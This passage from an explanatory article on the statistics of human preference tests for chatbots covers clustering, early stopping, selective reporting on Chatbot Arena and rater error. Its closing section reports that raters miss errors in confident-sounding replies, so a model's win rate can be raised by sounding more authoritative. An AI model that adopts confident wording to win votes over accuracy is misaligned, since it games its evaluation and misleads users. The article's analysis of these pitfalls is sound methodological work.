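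$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

The triple sum compares every pair of votes within each cluster. A pair adds to the total if both votes went the same way and subtracts from it if they went different ways. If the votes in a cluster agree no more often than expected by chance, the additions and subtractions roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

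A quicker calculation gives the same answer. For each rater, take the number of votes that A won, subtract the number expected at the overall win rate, and square the result. Add the squares, take the square root of the sum, and divide by the total number of votes. Suppose the developer's 116 wins came from the 20 raters as follows.

| Votes for A out of ten | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
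|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The expected number is 5.8 votes per rater. The squared differences from that number add up to 91.2, whereas independent votes would give about 49. The clustered standard error is therefore $\sqrt{91.2}/200$, or 4.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the votes were independent.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about 9.3 for DROP, so its 9,622 questions gave roughly the same precision as 1,000 independent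 ones.

These figures are not preference data, and one rater's votes may be less correlated than a model's answers about one passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, while a rater who likes A's style may still choose B when A makes an obvious mistake. But the figures show that the ordinary formula can be badly wrong even with thousands of observations, and that the size of the error varies too much from test to test for a standard correction.

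### When there are few clusters

The clustered formula uses the clusters in the sample to estimate how much clusters differ, so it needs a reasonable number of them. With 20 raters, one or two unusual people can change the estimate considerably.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where each group of questions had its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. In small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals contained the overall rate as often as they should have. The Wilson interval had done well with independent answers, but it failed here too because it ignores the groups. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the overall rate as often as they should at every sample size. These intervals are based on many combinations of an overall rate and a degree of clustering, with more weight on those that make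 the observed results likely.

The simulation was a hard test for the clustered formula because Bowyer and colleagues chose settings that imply an average correlation of about 0.6 within groups, far above the 0.1 assumed for the developer's raters. The Bayesian model also had an advantage, since it assumed the same distributions that had generated the data. But in their further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as well as the normal approximation.

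A developer who doesn't want to fit a Bayesian model can compute each rater's win rate for A and treat the 20 win rates as the data. For the raters in the table, the average is 58% and the standard deviation is 22 percentage points. The usual interval for the average, which uses the $t$ distribution to allow for the small sample, is 47.7% to 68.3%. This is a little wider than the 48.6% to 67.4% from the clustered formula.

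### Raters and prompts overlap

Each vote in the developer's test belongs to two clusters, because it shares a rater with nine other votes and a prompt with 19 others. Statisticians call such clusters crossed. Grouping the votes only by rater ignores the agreement between different raters who saw the same prompt, and grouping them only by prompt ignores each rater's habits.

The earlier derivation still works if it counts both kinds of pair. With $\rho_r$ for two votes by the same rater on different prompts, and $\rho_p$ for two votes on the same prompt by different raters, the design effect is

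$$1+9\rho_r+19\rho_p$$

If both correlations are 0.1, the design effect is 3.8. The 200 votes then carry about as much information as 53 independent votes, and the approximate Wilson interval is 44.6% to 70.3%. Prompts add more to the design effect than raters do because the developer used fewer prompts than raters.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring these links. In one of their datasets, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They used this dataset to simulate two models, one that matched the human ratings as closely as possible and a worse one with 30% of its ratings scrambled. They calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

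With 5,000 ratings and plain accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when the same raters rated every conversation. In a second dataset, groups of people had each rated a batch of 20 social media comments. Keeping those batches together in the simulation raised the budget needed for a significant result from 500 ratings to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few budgets, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. They studied safety and toxicity ratings, and individual raters may be more or less consistent when they choose between chatbots.

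### What a developer can do about it

The most direct remedy is to take one vote from each person. This removes clustering by rater but not by prompt. If 200 people vote once each on the same ten prompts, every prompt still has 20 votes, and a prompt correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9. The developer would need 200 prompts as well as 200 people to make the votes independent. Applying the rule to votes already collected is wasteful, because keeping one random vote from each of the 20 raters would leave only 20 votes. The full set carried about as much information as 105 independent votes, even after allowing for clustering by rater.

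Resampling keeps all the votes. A computer draws 20 raters at random, with replacement, from the 20 in the study, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the win rate from all the votes of the raters it drew. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the win rates forms an interval. The computer has to draw raters rather than votes, because drawing the 200 votes separately would break up the clusters and reproduce the binomial standard error. For crossed clusters, it can draw both raters and prompts in each round. Like the clustered formula, this method is unreliable with few clusters, and ten prompts are very few.

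A mixed-effects model describes the raters and prompts explicitly. For a pairwise vote, a simple version is

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\beta+u_r+v_x$$

where $u_r$ is rater $r$'s leaning towards A and $v_x$ is the advantage that prompt $x$ gives A. The model treats both as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. It can handle raters who cast different numbers of votes, and it shows whether raters or prompts are the larger source of uncertainty.

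But $\beta$ describes a typical rater on a typical prompt, while the win rate is an average over all raters and prompts. If $\beta$ corresponds to a 70% chance of winning and the leanings have a combined standard deviation of 1.5 on this scale, A's win rate is only about 65%. A developer who fits such a model has to do that averaging before reporting a win rate.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used several of these methods in an experiment on personalised chatbots. Each of 530 participants completed four trials, talking in each with four models whose identities were hidden. When participants chose their favourite first reply, they picked the model trained on individual preferences in 31.8% of trials and the ordinary model in 22.0%. With clustered standard errors, the odds of choosing the personalised model were estimated at 1.46 times those of choosing the ordinary one, with an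 interval of 1.30 to 1.65. For scores from 0 to 100, the researchers used a mixed-effects model that gave each participant a separate baseline. To analyse successive turns, they added a baseline for each conversation.

A personal baseline allows for people who give every model high scores, but not for someone who favours the same model in all four trials. That would need a separate term for each person's preference for each model. Kirk and colleagues also report one result from a "trial bootstrap". If this resamples trials individually, it ignores the correlation between trials by the same person. Neither omission is likely to matter much, because each person did so few trials. The bootstrap data average 3.7 trials per person, so a correlation of 0.1 would make the correct standard error about 13% larger than one that assumes independent trials.

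### More raters, more prompts or repeat votes

It is cheaper to avoid clustering than to correct for it. When $R$ raters all judge the same $P$ prompts, the variance of the win rate is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{\rho_r}{R}+\frac{\rho_p}{P}+\frac{1-\rho_r-\rho_p}{RP}\right]$$

The developer can reduce the first term only by adding raters and the second only by adding prompts. The table shows the gain from several changes, assuming both correlations are 0.1 and A's true win rate is 58%.

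| Design | Votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, the same 10 prompts | 200 | 6.8 points |
| The same, with every comparison made twice | 400 | 6.4 points at best |
| 40 raters, the same 10 prompts | 400 | 5.9 points |
| 20 raters, the same 20 prompts | 400 | 5.4 points |
| 20 raters, 10 different prompts each | 200 | 4.8 points |
| 200 raters, one vote each on 200 prompts | 200 | 3.5 points |

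Giving every rater different prompts requires no extra votes and helps more than doubling the votes on the old prompts. The developer has to find 200 prompts, though, which is easy for general chat but expensive if a specialist has to write each one. Asking the same people to repeat their votes helps least. Repeats show how consistent raters are but provide no information about other people or prompts. Miller derives a similar limit for models that answer the same questions repeatedly. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

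Studies seem at first to conflict on how many people should judge each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the smallest adequate budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

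Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. *Forest vs Tree* compares models by how well they reproduce human ratings, and many ratings per item helped most when the measure depended on the full spread of opinion. One rating of a comment can't show whether people are divided 90–10 or 60–40 about it. A win rate is an average over prompts, so it doesn't require an accurate result for each one. *Forest vs Tree* also treats ratings of different items as independent, which leaves out the effect of using the same people throughout. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the objective, and cites a result that favours new items over repeat labels when the budget is large, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. For a developer who wants one overall win rate, new prompts are usually more useful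 than extra votes on the same prompts. Many votes per prompt make sense if the developer wants to know which prompts divide people.

Concentrating votes on the most revealing prompts can help when a few types of prompt contain most of the difference between two systems. A small first round of votes can find those types, and a second can concentrate on them. If the differences are spread across many types, Lee proves that no such strategy does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type its natural share of the votes. Lee's measure of difference squares each type's lead, so a type on which A loses heavily counts as much as one on which A wins heavily. The two-round method is therefore good for detecting that the systems differ, but its raw win rate would describe the selected prompts, not the ones that users send.

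*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which collected pairwise votes on synthetic speech in Indian languages, reports that rankings of several systems usually settled with 100 to 200 raters, meaning that their rank correlation with the ranking from all the data was at least 0.95. Five systems needed about 200 raters and seven only about 100, but this criterion is stricter for five because swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90, compared with 0.96 for seven. The intervals around the systems' scores were still fairly wide at that point, so a stable ranking doesn't mean that the gaps between them are known precisely.

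### Three assessors and 150 prompts

Reporting a separate interval for each rater avoids pooling votes that aren't independent. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, a study of language models meant to answer in line with a particular framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. They compared a baseline model with a version also trained on about 2,800 answers that experts had written or approved. The three senior scholars who had led the teams that produced those answers each wrote 50 new prompts, then each judged the two models' replies to all 150 without knowing which model wrote which. They could choose either reply, call a tie or say that both had failed.

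The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the expert-trained model, with the published 95% Wilson intervals for each assessor's total.

| | Prompts by assessor 1 | Prompts by assessor 2 | Prompts by assessor 3 | All 150 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 64% (own) | 18% | 24% | 35.3% (28.1% to 43.3%) |
| Assessor 2 | 94% | 44% (own) | 36% | 58.0% (50.0% to 65.6%) |
| Assessor 3 | 82% | 38% | 62% (own) | 60.7% (52.7% to 68.1%) |

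Assessor 1 preferred the expert-trained model 53 times and the baseline 11 times. The interval for the expert-trained model's win rate still lies entirely below 50% because Sencar and colleagues kept this assessor's other 86 judgements, all ties or double failures, in the total. Among the 64 decisive votes, the expert-trained model won 83%, with a Wilson interval of about 72% to 90%.

Each interval is a reasonable estimate of one assessor's preferences. Assessor 2 judged each prompt once, so no two of those 150 votes share a prompt, and the rater is fixed, not sampled from a larger group. The interval estimates the share of votes assessor 2 would give the expert-trained model over many more prompts, written in equal numbers by the same three authors. It is probably a little too wide for this, because taking exactly 50 prompts from each author removes some chance variation. It is too narrow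 for prompts by other authors, because the result depended heavily on who wrote the prompts.

The scholars might have favoured the expert-trained model on their own prompts, perhaps because they had written them with their own teams' answers in mind. Comparing each assessor's votes on their own prompts with their votes on the others can't show whether they did, because the model may do better on some prompts than on others. Assessor 1 gave the expert-trained model 64% on their own prompts and 21% on the others, but the other two assessors gave it 94% and 82% on Assessor 1's prompts. Sencar and colleagues found no consistent tendency across the three.

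Pooling the table's cells gives a fairer comparison, because every assessor and every set of prompts then has equal weight on both sides. The expert-trained model won 56.7% of 150 judgements on assessors' own prompts and 48.7% of 300 judgements on other people's. Chance could easily produce that gap. In a second comparison, between the baseline and a version with further training on preference data, the corresponding figures were 45.6% and 45.8%. So there is little sign of favouritism, though a bias of a few percentage points is still possible.

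Sencar and colleagues checked the overall result by taking the majority verdict on each prompt and counting each prompt once. This deals with the dependence between three votes on the same pair of replies, and the expert-trained model still had a clear lead over the baseline. The assessors often disagreed about individual prompts. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.18 for this comparison. Low agreement makes any single verdict less trustworthy, but it also means that the second and third votes on a prompt added information. If kappa is a rough guide to the correlation between votes on the same prompt, the design effect for prompts is about 1.4.

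The majority verdict still reflects only these three assessors' preferences. Pooling all 450 judgements as if they were independent would give the expert-trained model 51.3%, with a Wilson interval of 46.7% to 55.9%. The assessors' individual shares were 35%, 58% and 61%, so a fourth assessor could easily fall outside that interval, and the average for a larger group of scholars might too. Treating the three shares as a random sample of assessors gives an interval of roughly 17% to 86% for the average share. More prompts would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three assessors.

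All three assessors favoured the expert-trained model, but three is a small sample. The Wilson interval for the share of assessors who would do the same starts at 44%. Sencar and colleagues chose the three because of their part in developing the framework, rather than at random. Having helped to develop it makes them well qualified to judge whether an answer follows it, but scholars who had no part in that work might judge differently, and an interval calculated from these votes can't show by how much.

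## Sampling, early stopping and selective reporting

The interval of 51% to 65% accounts only for random variation, even after the developer widens it to allow for clustering. It assumes that the raters and prompts were a random sample of the population of interest, that the developer fixed the number of votes beforehand, and that the developer would have published the result whatever it was. If one of these assumptions is false, the measured win rate can be further from the true one than the interval indicates, and collecting more votes in the same way may not help.

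Suppose that A wins 65% of the votes from people under 40 and 51% of the votes from older people. If A's users are evenly divided between the two groups, its true win rate is 58%. But if 80% of the raters are under 40, the expected result is 62.2%. With 200 votes, the interval is wide enough that it will usually still contain 58%. With a million independent votes, it would run from about 62.1% to 62.3% and almost certainly exclude the true rate.

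### Who voted

Prolific argues in its introduction to *HUMAINE* that open voting sites like Arena probably attract too many tech-savvy people. Prolific recruits paid participants, so it has an interest in making that argument, but its own data show that the choice of raters can matter.

Petrova and colleagues recruited HUMAINE's 23,404 participants to fill 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The researchers then compared each of the 28 models' rank within a group to its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans and second among Britons aged 18 to 34, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

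A shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a small change in win rates. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move a model several places, and chance alone would cause some movement. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally, and the larger shifts for age are probably real. Participants chose their own topics, however, so the rankings could differ because older and younger people asked about different things, not because they have different tastes.

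Prolific's June 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*, found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure mainly describes people's style of judging, such as which qualities decide their choice, rather than which model they choose, so it conflicts with these results less than it first seems to. However, Prolific also argues that demographics are a poor guide to how any one person will vote, but that small tendencies can still change a group's ranking when models are close.

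Suppose that 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer A to B, with equal numbers in each group. Someone who guessed every vote from the rater's age would be right only 55% of the time. The difference between the groups accounts for $0.05^2=0.0025$ of the total variance of 0.25, or 1%. Yet the two groups rank A and B in opposite orders. With 2,000 independent votes per group, each win rate would have a standard error of only 1.1 points, so the reversal would be easy to detect.

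### Weighting the votes to match a population

Post-stratification corrects for having too many raters from one group. The analyst calculates a win rate $\hat p_g$ for each group $g$ and weights it by the group's share of the population, $w_g$:

$$\hat p_{\text{post}}=\sum_g w_g\,\hat p_g$$

In the example with 80% younger raters, giving each age group a weight of one half brings the win rate from 62.2% back to 58%, but it also makes the estimate less precise. With 200 independent votes, only 40 would come from older raters, and those 40 would count for half the result. The standard error would rise from 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points.

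Petrova and colleagues apply the same idea to their fitted model. Each chatbot has a baseline strength and separate adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers average the adjustments using census data. Because the adjustments are added together, the model can't represent a preference that exists only in a combination of groups, such as older people with particular politics.

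Post-stratification assumes that the raters in each group resemble the people in that group who didn't take part. People over 55 who complete paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and giving their votes more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

The method also corrects only for the characteristics the analyst uses. HUMAINE's weights left out gender, education and socioeconomic status. Prolific's later report suggests that important differences may not be demographic. Raters who had shown a particular pattern of judgement were 2.7 times as likely as chance would predict to show it again, and demographics hardly predicted who had which pattern. A sample that matches the census on age can therefore still contain an unusual mix of these patterns.

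The census isn't always the right target for weighting, because it describes everyone in a country, while a company that makes a homework helper wants to know what students prefer. HUMAINE's weights also can't extend its results beyond the US and the UK.

Weighting doesn't correct for votes that don't express a preference between the responses. On an open site, some people may vote just to make a favourite model win. Arena filters out conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These filters can still miss manipulation that resembles ordinary voting.

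### Which prompts they used

Two good chatbots often do about equally well on trivial prompts, so including these prompts pushes the win rate towards 50%. If chatbot A wins 70% of votes on demanding prompts and 50% on trivial ones, its win rate on an even mix is 60%. A developer then needs about 194 decisive votes for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, compared with about 47 if every prompt is demanding.

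The 60% win rate is reasonable if half of what users send is trivial. It is misleading if the developer uses it to predict how A will do on difficult work, or if the test contains far more small talk than real use does.

Arena results show that the choice of prompts can greatly affect how two models compare. In LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but fell well behind on hard ones. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts, but Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440 on expert prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Opus would win about 49% of decisive votes against Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

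Dilution by easy prompts can't fully explain that result, because it can shrink a lead but not reverse it. Opus must have done slightly worse than Grok on at least some of the other prompts. The people who write expert prompts may also judge differently from other visitors, so the raters as well as the prompts may account for the difference. Expert prompts have little influence on the general score because they make up only 5.5% of the total, according to Arena's changelog.

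Sites also decide which prompts to count. Since July 2025, Arena has capped the number of conversations it keeps for each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of submitted votes. The cap stops a few popular prompts from dominating the scores, but the scores no longer exactly reflect the mix of prompts that visitors send.

Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in their NeurIPS presentation that changes in the mix of prompts also make it risky to retire models early. A model that leaves the site keeps a score based on older prompts, while a newer model is scored on different ones. If the newer prompts are harder, the old votes may be a poor guide to how the two models would compare today.

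### When the developer stopped counting

A developer might collect votes in batches of 40, check the Wilson interval after each batch, and stop as soon as it excludes 50%. This makes a false winner much more likely. Even if A and B are equally good, A's observed win rate varies randomly above and below 50% as the votes come in, and every check is another chance for the interval to exclude 50%.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for medical trials comparing two equally good treatments. The middle column below shows how often at least one check reaches the usual 5% significance level. The last column gives the stricter p-value each check must reach to keep the overall rate at 5%.

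| Number of checks | Chance of a false winner | Corrected threshold for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The chance of finding a false winner rises more slowly than 5% per check because the checks share data. The second check, for example, includes all the votes from the first. But the chance keeps rising, and a developer willing to keep checking forever is certain to find one eventually.

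Pocock's calculations assume normally distributed measurements and evenly spaced checks, and he reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020) cites a simulation with five checks that produced false positives up to 14.3% of the time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives about 19% for five interim analyses. That appears to be an error, since 19% is Pocock's figure for ten checks.

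Stopping early also exaggerates real differences. After 40 votes, the Wilson interval for A's win rate lies entirely above 50% only if A has won at least 27, or 67.5%. A developer who stops at 40 votes because the interval is above 50% will report a win rate of at least 67.5%, even if A's true rate is 55%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of votes in advance and keep to it. Looking at the early results is then harmless, because they don't affect when the voting ends. Stopping because the money has run out is also harmless if the developer would have stopped at the same point with a different result.

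A developer who wants the option of stopping early can plan for it with Pocock's method, which uses the same strict threshold at every check. The developer must fix the number of checks beforehand. With five checks, one after every 40 votes, A would have to win 28 of the first 40 to end the test at the first check. If the voting continued to the end, A would need 118 wins in 200. The developer's actual result of 116 wins, with a p-value of 0.024, would fall just short.

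Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how medical statisticians later came to prefer more conservative rules, such as the O'Brien–Fleming method, which makes it very hard to stop early and saves most of the 5% for the end. With five checks, A would need 35 wins to stop after the first 40 votes, but 116 wins would pass at the last check, where the threshold is about 0.041. The same votes can count as significant under one plan and not under the other, so the developer has to choose the plan before seeing any of them.

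Two other methods give the developer more freedom over when to check the results. With an alpha-spending function, the developer decides in advance how quickly to use up the allowed 5% chance of a false positive as votes come in, but can choose the times of the checks later. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each vote, and in 95% of studies every interval contains the true win rate. The developer can therefore stop at any time, but the intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Both methods still need a standard error that allows for clustering if raters or prompts repeat.

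Planned checks can end a test early when one system is clearly better, which saves money and raters' time. The problem arises only when a developer checks repeatedly and then reports an interval calculated as if there had been a single check.

### Many systems and many questions

Testing several systems at once creates a similar problem. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the developer tests every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs will appear to differ by chance. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, so under the same conditions we would expect about 19 false differences.

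The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, each p-value would have to be below about 0.0011, so a system would need 124 wins in 200 votes instead of 114. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but it misses more real differences. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold slightly after each difference it accepts.

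Comparing only two systems can still produce false positives if the developer splits the votes by topic. If A and B are equally good on all ten topics, at least one topic has about a 40% chance of showing a significant difference. A developer who reports that "users prefer A for travel advice" should mention the other nine topics or, better, test travel advice again with new votes.

Separate confidence intervals for each model don't show whether the model at the top of a leaderboard is really the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) examined this with simulated data based on a leaderboard of accuracy scores. With new samples of prompts, the model in first place was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. A method that allows for all the comparisons instead produced lists of 8 to 35 possible winners. The researchers found the same instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena.

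Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. For the worst rank, the site counts every model that could be ahead if this model's true score were at the bottom of its interval and the others' were at the top of theirs. The range is more informative than a single rank, but like any rule based on overlapping intervals, it is stricter than a test of the difference between two scores.

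### The best of ten identical systems

Selective reporting can produce a winner even when every individual test is sound. Imagine that a developer gives ten names to the same system and tests each "variant" with 200 votes against an equally good rival. Every variant has a true win rate of 50%, and the standard error is 3.54 points. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant's expected win rate is

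$$50\%+1.54\times3.54\%\approx55.4\%$$

About a quarter of the time, the best variant's Wilson interval will lie entirely above 50%. If the developer publishes only the best variant's result, the coverage of the 95% interval drops to about 75%. Readers can't tell that anything is wrong, because the reported votes are real and the formula is correct.

The expected result depends on how many variants the developer tries and how many votes each one gets:

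| Identical variants | 200 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.0% | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| 27 | 57.1% | 53.2% | 51.8% |

More votes reduce the error from selecting the best-scoring variant, but not the error from recruiting the wrong raters. The confidence interval shrinks at the same rate as the selection error, so it misses the true win rate just as often. Testing the selected variant again with fresh votes removes the upward bias, because those votes weren't used to choose it. If its true win rate is 50%, the expected result of the second test is also 50%.

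Real variants usually differ, so picking the one with the highest score tends to find a better system, but chance inflates that score. If the ten variants' true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.54 points, the same as the standard error, the highest scorer will have an observed win rate of about 57.7% on average. Its true win rate will average about 53.8%, so half of its apparent lead over 50% comes from chance.

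The same thing happens when a developer analyses one set of votes in several ways and picks the best result. In the earlier example with 50 ties, A's win rate could be 45%, 57.5% or 60%, depending on the tie rule. Writing down the tie rule, the question and how raters will be excluded before the test prevents the developer from choosing them to suit the results.

### Private tests on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* used data from about two million battles to examine whether this kind of selection was happening on Chatbot Arena. Many of the researchers were from Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased models under anonymous names and didn't have to publish all the scores. They identified 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. Meta's tests came shortly before it released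 Llama 4.

To see what a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can withhold the lower score benefits from this noise. With intervals of about 21 points either side, keeping the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

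The two sides also disagreed about how large the effect is with many variants. The paper's estimates are inconsistent, since a summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the simulated variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

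LMArena's figure is plausible for variants that are equally good. By the arithmetic above, the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would win about 52.1% of the time against an equal opponent, a lead of about 14 points. Larger gains require real differences between the variants. LMArena considers those gains legitimate, because a good test should help companies find their best models.

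That defence is reasonable but incomplete. Arena's visitors may prefer a different variant from the one other users would choose, and fresh votes from the same visitors won't show the difference. A company that tests 27 variants also has an advantage over one that tests a single model. The researchers showed in a simulation that testing more variants could let a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one. LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment and said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. However, the researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in their sample.

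Companies also receive data from the battles their models take part in. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models (about 9%) separately from models with only their weights public (about 30%), and the two shares together come close to LMArena's figure.

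Such data may help a company do well on the test without making its model better in general. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts drawn from Arena. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

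### Llama 4 and the change of rules

In the Llama 4 episode of April 2025, the model with the published score was not the one that people could download. Meta had submitted a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site. Even a narrow confidence interval for the experimental version did not show how the downloadable version would perform.

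LMArena updated its policies after this episode and promised further changes in its reply to the paper. It would mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would also label the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a broader rule, under which any model tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" label after its release until it has enough fresh votes.

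Arena's 30 April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Nobody can pause or end a test of a public model once it has begun, so a company cannot stop the test at a favourable moment.

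*The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for Arena to publish every score permanently and to strictly limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time. The April policy and a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, do neither. Companies may still test several variants privately, subject to the site's capacity, and may withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete.

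The preliminary label therefore matters, but its value depends on whether the old votes are still counted later. If a company tests ten identical variants against an equally good rival, with 1,000 votes each, and picks the highest-scoring one, that variant's expected observed win rate is 52.4%. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to its total would reduce the expected rate to about 50.8%, and counting only the fresh votes would reduce it to 50%.

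## Whether the preferred response is the better one

If the 58% is precise, the raters and prompts represent real users, and nobody chose the result after seeing it, the developer can say that users prefer A. To say that A is the better conversational partner, the developer must also assume that raters can detect what makes a reply good, that they give each quality the weight it deserves, and that the reply they like on the spot is the one that benefits them later. Someone who asks for medical advice could miss a wrong dose, choose a vague reply because it was warm, or be delighted with a plan that goes badly a month later.

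### What raters notice

Confident wording seems to make factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and also collected replies without either instruction. Crowdworkers, who were told to check Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each reply contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

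| Style of reply | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found errors about three times as often in cautious replies as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors in 24.6% of authoritative replies and only 12.5% of cautious ones. Chance could explain the difference between the researchers' two figures, because they checked only about 60 replies in each style, and they accept that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. Chance can't plausibly explain why the crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of authoritative replies when the researchers found them in 24.6%. These crowdworkers were also looking for errors, which someone who only has to say which reply is better may not do.

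The models in that study are old, and people can do better when two answers differ in little besides accuracy. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one of two long answers and tried not to change its style. Three annotators called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose an answer, they chose the more accurate one 76.83% of the time.

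Out of every 100 judgements, about 63 favoured the more accurate answer, 19 favoured the other and 18 were ties. If annotators who missed the errors were equally likely to pick either answer, about 19 of the 63 chose the more accurate answer by chance, and the annotators caught the errors in roughly 44 cases. This estimate is crude because the two answers also differed in other ways, and an annotator could have noticed a wrong date and still preferred the answer that contained it.

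When raters miss errors at random, the win rate moves towards 50%, as it does when they click carelessly. Hosking and colleagues found that whether raters noticed errors depended on the response's tone. This is a bigger problem, because a developer could raise a model's win rate just by making its responses sound more confident.

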